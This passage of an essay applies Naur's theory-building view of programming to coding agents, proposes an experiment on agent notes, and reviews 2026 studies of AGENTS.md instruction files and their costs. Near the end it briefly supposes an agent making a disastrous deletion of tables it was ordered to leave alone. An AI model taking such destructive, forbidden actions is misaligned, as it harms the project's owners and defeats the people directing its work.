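Naur's argument is weaker for agents than for programmers. The first group's understanding of the compiler was in their heads, where nobody could copy it, but what an agent learns during a job is text in its context window, which a harness can save. Liu's fresh agents lost little when they had the complete record, so on small tasks the record seems to hold most of what Naur thought only people could. His objection becomes serious again on a project whose record is too long for any agent to read in full.

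KC and Budathoki's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its tests checked whether a repair worked, and a patch like those of Naur's second group could pass every test. A better experiment would have agents make several changes in a row that the existing design already provides for, since patches do most of their damage later. One agent would have the code alone, another the code and its predecessor's notes, and a third its own complete history. Judges who did not know which agent made which change would count how often each agent used the existing facilities.

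If the agent with notes used the design as well as the agent with the full history did, Naur's claim would be wrong for projects of that size. A defender could reply that the agent had rebuilt the theory with the help of the notes, but the claim would then be only that readers have to do some thinking, which few people would dispute. If the agent with notes did no better than the agent with the code alone, Naur's claim would have strong support.

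### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. It may cover how to build and test the program, the preferred style and the structure of the code. Every agent on the project gets the same file, so controlled tests of these files offer some evidence on whether a general document helps a newcomer.

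*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four common coding agents on SWE-bench and on CTXBench, a new collection of recent problems from less popular projects whose developers had written such files themselves.

| Who wrote the file | Share of tasks solved | Cost and number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A language model | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | Higher |
| The project's developers | Slightly higher, possibly by chance | Higher |

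*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a test of files that coding teams already used and reports that the files raised the cost of running the model by about 20%. The increase was consistent across all of them.

The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, ran more tests and explored the code more widely, but none of this clearly led to more solved tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* offers three possible reasons for such a result. The average benefit may be small, the files may help on some tasks and do harm on others, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the benefit. The files add cost in all three cases.

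There is probably less evidence on files written by developers than on files written by models. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) surveyed about 40 projects and left out those in SWE-bench because none of them maintains an AGENTS.md file. The results for developers' files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* therefore presumably come only from the newer collection.

For their own test, the researchers chose three Python projects with files that they rated good or excellent and that ran from 248 to 1,236 words. Two agents attempted each task three times with each of three ways of supplying the project's context, and hidden tests checked whether the change worked. Every task appears under all three conditions, so a hard task can't make one condition look worse than another. But the initial batch had only 12 tasks, enough to detect only a large effect.

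In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the files did not work as overviews of the code. Naur would have expected this, since the overview is the part meant to convey the program's theory. A simpler explanation is that the overview repeats what an agent can learn from the code. This might also be why files written by a model did slightly worse, if the difference is real, since a model summarising a project from its code can add little that another model couldn't find there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* recommends including only specific instructions that the codebase doesn't already provide.

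That advice favours the company's order about the old tables, which isn't in the code. These tests wouldn't show the order's value, though, because they count solved programming tasks, and an agent doesn't solve more of them by leaving something alone. An instruction that prevented one disastrous deletion in a thousand runs would appear in such a test only as a small extra cost.

Short practical instructions may be worth the space they take up in every session. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a single line with the exact test command could save an agent several failed attempts. For the payment database, the file could contain the order with a pointer to the decision record, the command that runs the totals test, and a warning that the export function shortens long names. It wouldn't need a list of the tables, since a successor can get that from the database.
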